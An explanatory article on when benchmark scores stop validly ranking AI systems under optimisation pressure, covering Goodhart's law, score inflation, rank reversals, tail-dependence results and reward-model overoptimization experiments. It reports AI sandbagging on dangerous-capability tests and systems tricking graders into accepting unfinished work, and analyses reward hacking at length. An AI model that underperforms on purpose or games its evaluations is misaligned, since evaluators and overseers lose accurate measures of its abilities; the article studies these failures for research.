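# When a single benchmark score stops validly ranking AI systems under optimisation pressure

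## What does it mean for a benchmark score to rank AI systems validly?

An AI benchmark is a set of test tasks and a rule for marking the answers. Developers use benchmarks to check whether a new model improves on the last one, companies quote the results in product releases, and leaderboard readers use them to compare systems. These uses depend on the assumption that a higher-scoring system has more of some quality people care about, such as programming skill. The assumption can hold when a benchmark is new and fail later, because developers see the scores and work to raise them. Economists and education researchers met the same problem decades earlier, and its best-known name, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy.

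### From test items to a ranking

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about a hundred papers critical of benchmarking, defines a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and performance metrics that a research community typically adopts as a shared way to compare models. Each item in a test dataset pairs an input with the answer that counts as right. The metric is the rule that turns a model's answers into a number.

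MNIST, an old and simple benchmark, has small greyscale images of handwritten digits as its items. The model must name each digit, and the metric is accuracy:

score = (items answered correctly) / (all items)

Other metrics measure error more finely than "correct or not", but most still average over the items. A leaderboard then publishes the models ranked by that average. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a philosophical study of what people may infer from benchmark results, counts the leaderboard as part of the benchmark, along with the learning problem, the data and the metric.

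A score averaged over a limited number of questions depends partly on luck. Suppose one system would answer 70% of an endless supply of similar questions correctly and another 66%. On a 500-question test, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 3 points, if luck affects the two scores independently. The weaker system would then score higher roughly one time in eleven, even if nobody tried to influence the result. Eriksson and colleagues cite an analysis of 24 leading language-model benchmarks in which no more than ten had repeated runs or reported statistical significance, so readers often cannot tell how much of a small lead is luck.

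### What the score stands for

The *intended quality* is the ability or property that people want the score to stand for. Hardly anyone cares about the 500 questions except as evidence of it. Nobody measures the intended quality directly. People use a *proxy* instead, which is a measurable quantity that takes its place, such as a benchmark score.

A benchmark score can fail to reflect the ability it is meant to measure even when nobody has cheated. Eriksson and colleagues describe a model that detected collapsed lungs in X-ray images with high accuracy. It turned out to be detecting the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, which was visible in most of the positive images. The model's performance dropped by over 20% when the researchers removed the images with drains from the training data. The accuracy figure was calculated correctly, but it was a mistake to interpret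 it as skill at diagnosis.

That distinction is central to the modern notion of validity, which comes from educational and psychological testing. *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* takes an older definition from a 1927 text, in which a test is valid if it measures what it purports to measure. On that view, a test is either valid or not. The 1999 professional standards, quoted by Lane (2023) in *Validity Evidence for Assessments*, instead define validity as "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" that a proposed use entails. On this view, validity comes in degrees and belongs to an interpretation of a score, so the same score can support one conclusion well and another badly.

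Freiesleben and Zezulka extend this view to AI. Under their procedure, anyone who wants to draw a conclusion from benchmark scores must state it precisely, list the assumptions that would have to hold for the scores to imply it, collect evidence for and against each assumption, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. For ImageNet, a well-known benchmark of labelled photographs, they reject the scores as estimates of how often a model errs at image classification in general, but accept the ranking as a fair guide to which models are better at the task.

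A benchmark ranks systems validly to the extent that evidence supports reading "A scored higher than B" as "A has more of the intended quality than B" for the systems and circumstances in question. That evidence may not hold when the circumstances change. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, a survey of American school testing, credit earlier researchers with showing that validity evidence from low-stakes tests is inadequate once schools are held accountable for the results. This can happen even if the test stays the same, because students and the people preparing them change what they do.

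### Pressure on the score

*Optimisation pressure* is any effort to raise the proxy by selecting or changing systems. A developer applies it by choosing between versions of a model according to their scores, and a training procedure applies it automatically by adjusting a model to increase its score. Applying it does not require dishonesty. Eriksson and colleagues mention that recipes for scoring well on benchmark set-ups circulate widely online, and someone who follows one may sincerely believe they are improving the model.

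The simplest form of optimisation pressure is *best-of-n*, which means producing n candidates, scoring them all and keeping the one with the highest score. The candidates may be sixteen answers to one question or ten versions of a model. Best-of-n doesn't change any candidate, so its whole effect comes from the choice among them. The pressure on the proxy increases with n, starting from none when n is 1.

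Even this mild procedure can raise the score without raising the quality. If ten versions of a model are equally good and their scores differ only by luck, the highest-scoring one will tend to score higher than its quality warrants. This excess is *score inflation*, and luck is only one of its sources.

### Level, gap and order

People draw three kinds of conclusion from benchmark scores, and inflation damages them at different points.

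A conclusion about a *level* concerns one system, for example that its quality is worth 70 points. Anyone who sets a threshold needs levels to be right. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk. A *gap* is the distance in quality between two systems, which matters to a buyer deciding whether the better one is worth a higher price. The *order* shows only which of the two is better. Ho and Polikoff draw a similar distinction in school testing between criterion-referenced tests, which measure what a student can do against an absolute standard, and norm-referenced tests, whose main purpose is to separate test takers from one another, often for selection.

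Suppose system A's intended quality is worth 70 points and system B's is worth 66.

| Inflation of A | Inflation of B | A's score | B's score | Still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 66 | levels, gap and order |
| 8 | 8 | 78 | 74 | gap and order |
| 2 | 5 | 72 | 71 | order only |
| 2 | 8 | 72 | 74 | none of them |

If inflation adds eight points to both systems' scores, both scores are too high, but A still leads by four points. If it adds 2 points to A and 5 to B, A leads by only one point. If it adds 2 to A and 8 to B, B leads by 74 to 72, and anyone who picks the higher-scoring system picks the worse one. A *rank reversal* is a pair of systems whose order on the proxy is the opposite of their order on the intended quality.

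The general condition follows from writing each score as quality plus inflation. If A is the better system, B overtakes it exactly when

inflation of B − inflation of A > quality of A − quality of B

In the last row of the table, the left side is 6 and the right side is 4. The condition does not include the total amount of inflation, so a benchmark on which every system gained 30 points would still identify the best system, though it would be useless for checking whether a system meets a threshold. Two systems one point apart change places if the weaker one gains slightly over a point more than the stronger one, while a pair 20 points apart stays in order unless the difference in gains reaches 20 points.

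A score can also understate a system's ability. Eriksson and colleagues discuss "sandbagging", which is deliberate underperformance on a test. They cite experimenters who prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do worse on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping up their results on harmless ones. A strong system that sandbags by 5 points can rank below a weaker one that doesn't sandbag.

If the levels are correct, the gap between them is correct, and if the gap is correct, so is the order, but neither converse holds. Correct order is therefore the weakest requirement for a benchmark. The order stays correct under any distortion that raises, squeezes or stretches all scores by the same rule, as long as higher quality still means a higher score. Scores are often squeezed near the top of a scale. On MNIST, current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, or 13 errors in every 10,000 images, which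 leaves almost no room for differences between good models to show.

Evidence from schools suggests that score inflation can be large and uneven. In *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) judged traditional validation methods inadequate for score gains on high-stakes tests and proposed a framework for separating meaningful gains from inflated ones. Daniel Koretz later told Tes, a British education magazine, that several American studies had found gains three to six times as large as they should have been. He added that newer research was starting to show that inflation varied between schools, with the pressure to raise scores greatest where scores were lowest. If a weaker competitor's score is inflated more than a stronger one's, the gap between them shrinks and can eventually reverse. The school findings don't show whether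 the makers of weaker AI systems push harder to raise scores than the makers of leading ones.

For more than two systems, *Kendall's tau* measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for fully reversed ones. Suppose the true order of five systems is A, B, C, D, E and a leaderboard shows B, A, C, D, E. The rankings agree on nine of the ten pairs, so tau is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the leaderboard instead showed E, A, B, C, D, the rankings would disagree on four pairs and tau would be 0.2.

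Tau gives equal weight to swaps anywhere in the ranking. Swapping D and E would also give 0.8, although only the swap of A and B changes which system a reader of the leaderboard would choose. A more serious problem is that nobody observes the intended quality directly, so any tau computed for real systems compares the leaderboard with another proxy, such as a newer test or a set of human judgements. The two proxies can agree because both are right or because both are inflated in the same way.

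### Where the worry comes from

In the 1970s the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the process it is meant to monitor. People now call this Campbell's law. One of his examples was a teaching programme in Texarkana that paid contractors for their pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought that achievement tests could be good indicators of general achievement under normal teaching, but would lose that value once scores became the goal of teaching.

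*Problems of Monetary Management*, a 1975 conference paper by the British economist Charles Goodhart (reprinted as Goodhart, 1984), examined Britain's troubled experience with a new approach to monetary policy adopted in 1971. In an often-quoted sentence, Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when policymakers put pressure on it "for control purposes". He was referring to the link between the quantity of money and national income. Central banks chose the measure of money that had tracked income most steadily and set targets for it, and the link then broke.

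*Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account of the episode that circulates online without a byline, reports that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. This is some evidence that targeting itself did harm, since the oil shock and the other upheavals of those years also affected the untargeted measures. The same account calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, so it hardly qualifies as a law in any strict sense.

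Later versions were worded more loosely. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The version most people quote today, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper about the auditing of British universities.

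Goodhart's sentence is more exact than the slogan and more useful for benchmarks, because it concerns a relationship between two quantities and predicts a tendency under a stated condition. The slogan is about the measure as a whole and doesn't specify whether it has become bad for measuring levels, gaps or order. Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, adds that the law concerns regularities that are real, not flukes of the data, but that depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. The AI equivalent is a correlation between benchmark scores and real ability among systems whose developers paid the benchmark little attention. That correlation may be genuine and still be a poor guide to systems whose developers trained with the benchmark in view.

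Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) argue in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that "Goodhart's law" refers to several distinct failures. All of them occur when people use a metric so heavily that optimising it further does nothing or does harm.

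## Why does selecting hard on a proxy weaken its link to what it stands for?

Manheim and Garrabrant sort these failures into four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The first two can arise just from selecting among unchanged candidates, while the last two require someone to act on the systems or on the score itself. The mechanisms often occur together.

### The four mechanisms

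Regressional failure comes from noise. An imperfect proxy reflects partly quality and partly error, so selecting for a high score also selects for error that raises the score. This happens, for example, when a developer keeps the highest-scoring of ten model versions. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this mechanism as unavoidable because every inexact measure contains some error.

Extremal failure happens when the link between proxy and quality holds over the range people have observed but breaks outside it. Sometimes the proxy was too simple from the start. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a reward model, which is trained on comparisons of answers to predict which one people would prefer. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra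 length has stopped helping. In other cases the relationship itself changes. If 3% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, a system that answers everything correctly scores 97%, and a system can score higher only by reproducing mistakes in the answer key. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats extremal failure as harder to anticipate than regressional failure, because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

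Causal failure happens when somebody raises the proxy in a way that doesn't raise the quality it stands for. Models that follow the answer format of a multiple-choice exam may tend to know more, because better training produces both. A developer who trains a model only on the format breaks that connection, because the score rises but the model's knowledge doesn't. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a similar case, in which a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills and so weakens the correlation between two tests.

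Adversarial failure requires an agent with its own goals that reacts to the choice of metric. The agent may be a developer whose sales depend on a leaderboard, or the tested system itself, if it can get the marking program to accept unfinished work. Manheim and Garrabrant call some of these cases "cobra effects", after a possibly untrue story in which a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India led people to breed cobras.

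### When the error follows a bell curve

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Write the proxy as

proxy = quality + error

and suppose that quality and error each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) across the candidates, that both average zero, and that the error is independent of the quality. From the formula that Gao and colleagues give, a candidate with a proxy score of m has

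expected quality = m × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. A candidate with a proxy score of 3 then has an expected quality of 1.5, and the other 1.5 is inflation.

In best-of-n selection, the pressure grows with n. If both variances are 1, the proxy has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. The winner among 100 candidates has an average proxy score of about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55, and its expected quality is half that.

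| Candidates | Winner's expected proxy | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The winner's expected quality never falls as candidates are added, because the fraction in the formula is always above zero, but further gains take many more candidates. The first nine extra candidates add 1.09 to expected quality, while going from 1,000 candidates to 10,000 adds only 0.43. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of error alone could not have caused the drop in quality they saw in their experiments with reward models.

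Selecting the best of several runs can change how systems rank when their error variances differ. Suppose system A would average 70 points over many runs of a test, with a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, and system B would average 68 with a standard deviation of 3. Each developer runs the test ten times and publishes the best result. A's published score then averages about 71.5 and B's about 72.6. B ranks higher on average because its scores vary three times as much, so it gains three times as much from the same amount of selection.

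Unequal noise can even make expected quality fall as the proxy score rises within a single pool. Suppose the quality variance is still 1, but half the candidates have an error variance of 0.25 and the other half have 9. Candidates with a proxy score of 2 then have an expected quality of about 0.78. Those with a score of 4 have an expected quality of only about 0.43, because about 99% of them come from the noisier half.

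As a remedy for regressional failure, *Embedded Agency* suggests "just use Bayes". For benchmark scores, this means moving each score towards the average, and moving noisier scores further. This requires an estimate of each system's error. Repeating the runs shows how much scores vary by chance, but not whether they contain an error that recurs in every run, such as the benefit of training on the answer format.

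### Why the tails matter

The mixed pool goes wrong because its largest errors are bigger than a single bell curve with the same overall variance would usually produce. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, examine how much such errors matter. They keep the equation above and the assumption that error is independent of quality, then calculate how the correlation between proxy and quality within the top-scoring share of candidates changes as that share shrinks.

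The answer depends mainly on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly large values become rare. In a normal distribution, they become rare very fast. In an exponential distribution, the probability falls by the same factor each time the value increases by one unit, whereas in a power law it falls by the same factor each time the value doubles, so enormous values remain possible.

| Quality | Error | As selection tightens |
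|---|---|---|
| normal | normal | correlation falls towards zero, extremely slowly, and expected quality keeps rising |
| spread evenly from 0 to 1 | exponential | expected quality levels off and correlation reaches zero |
| spread evenly from 0 to 1 | power law | expected quality rises, then drops back to the average without selection |
| power law | power law with a thinner tail | correlation approaches 1 |
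| power law | power law with a thicker tail | correlation turns negative |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when quality levels off and further selection is useless, and strong when the correlation turns negative and further selection does harm. In the fourth row, selection makes the proxy a better guide because the extreme scores come mostly from extreme quality.

In the harmful case, if quality lies between 0 and 1 and candidates need a proxy score of at least 10 to be selected, every selected candidate must have a large error, and the worst candidates need the largest. Under a power law, errors that must be large tend to exceed the required minimum by an amount proportional to that minimum. With one of the power laws in the paper, selected candidates of quality 0 have an average proxy score of about 16.7, compared with 16 for those of quality 1, so a higher score among selected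 candidates is a slight sign of lower quality.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rough guide to when selection can start to backfire if errors have thick tails. If proxy and quality correlate at 0.9 overall, selecting more narrowly than about the top half may be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. These limits are not universal. In one of the paper's own examples, where both distributions are power laws and the error's spread is 256 times smaller than the quality's, selection becomes harmful only around the top one in four million. Benchmark users therefore can't tell from an overall correlation alone how hard they can select.

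A small simulation in the same paper shows that optimising a proxy can do harm even when it correlates strongly with the true goal. A recommendation algorithm has one adjustable setting, and its user gradually becomes attached to whatever it has shown before. The measure of satisfaction underestimates this attachment. Measured and true satisfaction correlated at 0.8 across 100,000 random settings, but the setting with the highest measured satisfaction had a true satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best available setting. El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn against treating this as compelling evidence about practice, which is fair, since they chose how much the measure underestimates attachment.

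How the tail results apply to benchmarks depends on what quality means. An accuracy score cannot exceed 100%, so if quality is the share of all similar questions a system would answer correctly, the error (the gap between score and quality) is bounded too. If quality means usefulness after deployment, it has no lower limit. A system with an ordinary score might do great damage in use, and the error would then have a long tail even though the score did not. El-Mhamdi and Hoang raise this possibility but say their main theorems don't cover it, because error and quality would no longer be independent. They construct one case with such dependence, in which the worst candidates have the thickest-tailed errors and tighter selection eventually drives expected quality down without limit.

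### Staying close to the starting point

When developers train a language model against a reward model, they often try to avoid the dangerous extremes by keeping the model close to a starting point that already works. They subtract a penalty that grows with the KL divergence, which measures, in nats, how far the model's output distribution has moved from that starting point. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty guarantees little when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, which roughly means that their tail is thicker than any exponential.

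An extremely high reward can raise the average even if it appears only rarely. Suppose the starting model produces an answer with a reward above t with probability 1/t³, and training raises that probability to 1/t. The average reward then rises by roughly 1 or more. The KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.013 nats when t is 1,000, and only about 0.00003 when t is a million. If the reward instead has an exponential tail, with a starting probability of e^−t, the divergence is about 1 nat in both cases. With a heavy tail, some models can therefore have an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model, and they may be no better than it in true quality. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

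Their more encouraging theorem shows that expected quality grows without bound as the developer relaxes the penalty, provided the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. They prove similar results for selection above a threshold without a KL penalty, which is closer to a leaderboard, where nobody limits how far a developer may change a model.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found that their rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They searched for text with extreme rewards from the larger model. Using the best text they found for 1% of answers would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They did not search every possible text, so they could not rule out rare extremes. The catastrophic result also proves only that bad policies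 exist, and ordinary training may not find them.

Quality fell in Gao and colleagues' measurements even though the errors were light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors were not independent of quality, as the answers with the largest errors may have features that people dislike. They show how much independence matters with a counterexample in which quality follows a standard normal distribution. Candidates within one standard deviation of the average have scores with a normal error of standard deviation 2, and all other candidates have perfectly accurate scores. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet as the bar rises, mediocre candidates with large errors displace excellent ones with accurate scores, and the expected quality of those selected tends to zero, the average of the whole pool.

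On a real benchmark, there is little reason to assume that the error is independent of quality. A weaker developer might put more effort into raising the score, or a strong model might already be so near the top of the scale that its score can't be inflated further. In either case the error would depend on quality, and neither the encouraging theorems nor most of the discouraging ones would apply as stated.

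### Proxies that leave something out

A proxy can fail without any randomness if it omits part of what people want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a system that can change several attributes of the world. Its designer values all of them, but the objective it optimises includes only some. Limited resources force trade-offs between attributes.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designer of a content recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four. Their squares can total at most 100, representing limits on users' attention and interface space. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. A system that pursues only revenue and engagement quality can raise each to about 7.1, but if the other two fall to zero, the total is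 only 14.1. In their simulation, overall value first rose and then fell, whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

They prove that optimisation eventually takes overall value below any given level if three conditions hold. The proxy must stay fixed, pushing the world too far in any direction must be impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough to cause such a loss.

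A coding benchmark that counts passed tests but ignores security and readability is clearly this kind of incomplete proxy, though the rest of the model may not fit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a fixed set of possible states and an optimiser that runs to the limit, whereas better hardware and training methods may let developers improve the measured and unmeasured attributes together. Their theorem also describes one system over time rather than a comparison between systems. If two developers neglect security to the same extent, both models may become less secure while the benchmark still ranks the better one first.

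The same paper shows that small enough improvements in the proxy are guaranteed to improve overall value if the proxy contains the attributes people currently care about most and the system doesn't waste resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore recommend revising the proxy as conditions change.

Adding something to a proxy can do as much damage as leaving something out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a system can stay at an intermediate step or go on to a final goal. Reaching the goal brings a large reward, but the system must then go through a long period without any. If the proxy gives even a small reward for the intermediate step, the system gets the highest average proxy reward by staying there forever. Partial credit on a benchmark carries this risk if a system can collect it repeatedly, but much less if each task gives it only once.

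### How demanding it is to rule out rank reversals

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a proxy can never mislead. They compare policies, which are rules for how a system acts in each situation. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if the two could rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders, whether or not this ever happens.

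A household robot with three equally important rooms to clean illustrates the idea. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom never ranks a worse robot above a better one, though it misses some differences between robots. A proxy that counts only the attic ranks a robot that cleans just the attic above one that cleans the other two rooms. Counting all three rooms equally can also produce wrong rankings if the rooms differ in importance. If they are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, equal counting is safe because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the last room is worth 3 instead, equal counting is unsafe because that room is worth more than the other two together.

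Skalse and colleagues show that the requirement becomes almost impossible to meet once policies may act at random. Apart from the trivial case in which one of the two measures is constant, the only proxies that rule out every reversal are those that order all policies exactly as the true reward does. A made-up example shows why. Policies A, B and C have proxy scores of 0, 6 and 10 and true rewards of 0, 4 and 10, so the two measures agree on their order. A fourth policy tosses a coin to decide whether to behave like A or like C, so it averages 5 on both measures. B beats this policy on the proxy, 6 to 5, but loses to it on true reward, 4 to 5. Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy doesn't remove the problem.

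This result is strong, but the standard it uses is very strict. Skalse and colleagues also prove that some useful proxy without reversals exists for any finite set of policies, which is relevant because a leaderboard compares a limited number of systems. They don't show that any particular benchmark is such a proxy, or that it would remain one after somebody enters a new system. They acknowledge that their definition is conservative and that a hackable proxy may still be safe under limited optimisation.

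*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict test for hacking. The proxy must correlate with true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving, and hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy does. This test is useful to a developer checking whether training did harm. It is less useful for rankings, because ten systems could all beat the base policy and still be ranked in the wrong order.

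### Where quality turns

Skalse and colleagues' result relies on the fact that a policy's total reward is the sum, over all situations and actions, of the reward for taking that action in that situation multiplied by how often the policy does so. One can therefore draw each policy as a point whose coordinates are those frequencies, and each reward function as a direction in which reward increases. In 2023, Karwowski and colleagues gave a geometric account of why true reward can rise for a while and then fall as a proxy keeps rising.

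A two-dimensional example is enough to show how such a turn can arise. A developer has six weeks to divide between making a model more reliable and training it on benchmark-style questions. After x weeks of reliability work and y weeks of benchmark practice,

score = x + 2y

quality = 2x + y

Reliability work and practice each raise both the score and the quality, so the directions in which the two rise fastest are broadly similar, about 37 degrees apart. The score rises fastest when the developer adds two weeks of practice for every week of reliability work. The developer can keep to this ratio until all six weeks are allocated, with two on reliability and four on practice, which gives a score of 10 and a quality of 8. After that, the score can rise only if the developer moves time from reliability to practice, and each week moved adds 1 to the score and takes 1 from the quality. With all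 six weeks on practice, the score is 12 and the quality is 6.

The formulas for score and quality stayed the same throughout. Quality began to fall because the plan reached a limit and could then continue only along its edge, in a direction that lowered quality. If quality were 2x + 3y, moving time to practice along the same edge would raise it. The outcome depends on the angle between the edge and the direction in which quality rises fastest, as well as on how closely score and quality agree at the start.

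A developer who knew these angles could stop optimising in time, but in practice developers have to guess them or estimate them from other measurements. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Karwowski and colleagues' paper among works that discuss limiting optimisation power to reduce the risk from a misspecified objective. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that the breaking point of a general-purpose AI system cannot be located in advance. They add that the harmful outcome is plausibly the default under strong optimisation, because the favourable results need narrow conditions. That second claim goes further than the mathematics, because the harmful results also need conditions, such as thick-tailed errors or a binding limit on resources, and we can't tell from the theorems how often real benchmarks meet them.

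## How far can a reward model be optimised before real quality falls?

People cannot judge every answer that a language model produces during training, so developers have them compare a limited number, usually two at a time, and train a reward model on those comparisons. The reward model can then score millions of new answers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) list three uses for these scores in *Helping or Herding?*: training a language model to raise them through reinforcement learning, picking good answers for the model to imitate, and choosing between candidate answers in a finished system.

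The standard method (the Bradley–Terry model) ties the scores to preferences by

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred over the other. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Only score differences between answers to the same prompt matter, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the predictions.

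A reward model is trained on people's comparisons of a fixed set of answers, but optimisation moves the language model towards answers unlike any in that set. The reward model still scores these answers, though nobody has checked whether the scores reflect their quality.

### An artificial judge

Finding the point where quality starts to fall requires measuring quality repeatedly at different amounts of optimisation, and human judgements are too expensive for that. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project. They treated its output, the *gold score*, as the ground truth for the intended quality and did not optimise it directly.

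Gao and colleagues had a language model with 1.2 billion parameters write pairs of answers to the same prompts, and labelled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons, kept 10% for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They discarded two smaller proxies that did little better than chance.

Gao and colleagues then optimised against each proxy using best-of-n and, separately, reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm called PPO changed the language model itself in many small steps to make answers with high proxy scores more likely. They shifted the scores so that the starting model averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

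One of their sample prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters chose the answers. Its top choice from 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores on single prompts are erratic like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts. The gold model also scored the pothole answer above "A sponge", the correct answer, which shows a weakness of the set-up.

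### Measuring the distance travelled

To compare amounts of optimisation, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model:

KL = average of log(probability under the optimised model / probability under the starting model)

To calculate the KL divergence, take each answer's probability under the optimised model, divide it by its probability under the starting model, and average the natural logarithm of that ratio over answers from the optimised model. The result is in nats and is 0 when the models are identical. At 1 nat, an answer from the optimised model is typically about 2.7 times as likely under that model as under the starting model.

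For best-of-n, a formula replaces the measurement. Rank all possible answers by proxy score and let u be the share of the starting model's answers that score below a given one. For a single random answer, all values of u between 0 and 1 are equally likely. For the best of n, the density at u is n × u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 answers must all score lower. The log ratio is then log n + (n − 1) log u, and log u averages −1/n for the winning answer, so

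KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0 for n = 1, about 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Beyond that, each tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3 nats.

The derivation assumes that answers never repeat. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that the formula is an upper bound, though many papers had used it as an equality. In their simplest example, a model can give only two answers, each with probability one half. However large n becomes, best-of-n can at most pick the better answer every time, which is a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the n answers are unlikely to include repeats, as with long free-form text, but it can badly overstate the divergence for very short answers.

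### Where the gold score peaks

For small changes to a model, KL grows with the square of the change. Gao and colleagues therefore worked with its square root, d = √KL, which behaves more like an ordinary distance. Two formulas fitted the average gold scores well:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how strongly the gains fade. Both depend on the proxy and on the method, so a β from one formula can't be compared with a β from the other. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to extremal failure.

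The peaks follow from setting the slope to zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at

d = α / 2β, where it equals α² / 4β

The gold score peaks at a distance of α/2β, which a caption in the paper wrongly gives as the maximum score. At twice that distance, the formula predicts a gold score of zero, no better than the starting model.

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to n of about 1,400.

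| Answers to choose from (n) | KL in nats | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

Ten answers give 72% of the greatest possible gain. Past the peak, real quality falls slowly relative to the number of answers, dropping by 0.09 between 1,400 and 60,000. The last row is far outside anything anyone has tested and only shows what the formula implies.

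For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. It reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score equals βd

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when d = 4.5, a KL divergence of 20 nats. It returns to zero at e times the peak distance, here about 12.2. The formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

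Small errors in β move these peaks a long way. Lowering β by 10% in the two examples shifts the best-of-n peak from about 1,400 answers to about 6,100, and the reinforcement learning peak from 20 nats to 35.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the new gold scores well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. That sixtyfold increase in n raised d only from about 2.4 to 3.2. The test of the reinforcement learning formula was weaker because they had already seen the full curves when they chose its form, though they fitted its coefficients to the early part of each curve and checked them against the rest. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which rose roughly in proportion to d but not closely enough to extrapolate.

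### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models could be optimised further before real quality fell. For best-of-n, α and β changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size and only β fell as the proxy grew. A lower β means that real quality peaks later and higher, so Gao and colleagues could predict the gain from a larger reward model.

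More comparisons also helped, though the trend was less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were close to useless. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not change the gold score, while training on 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons would resist optimisation equally well, regardless of their size and amount of training data, but found only weak evidence for this.

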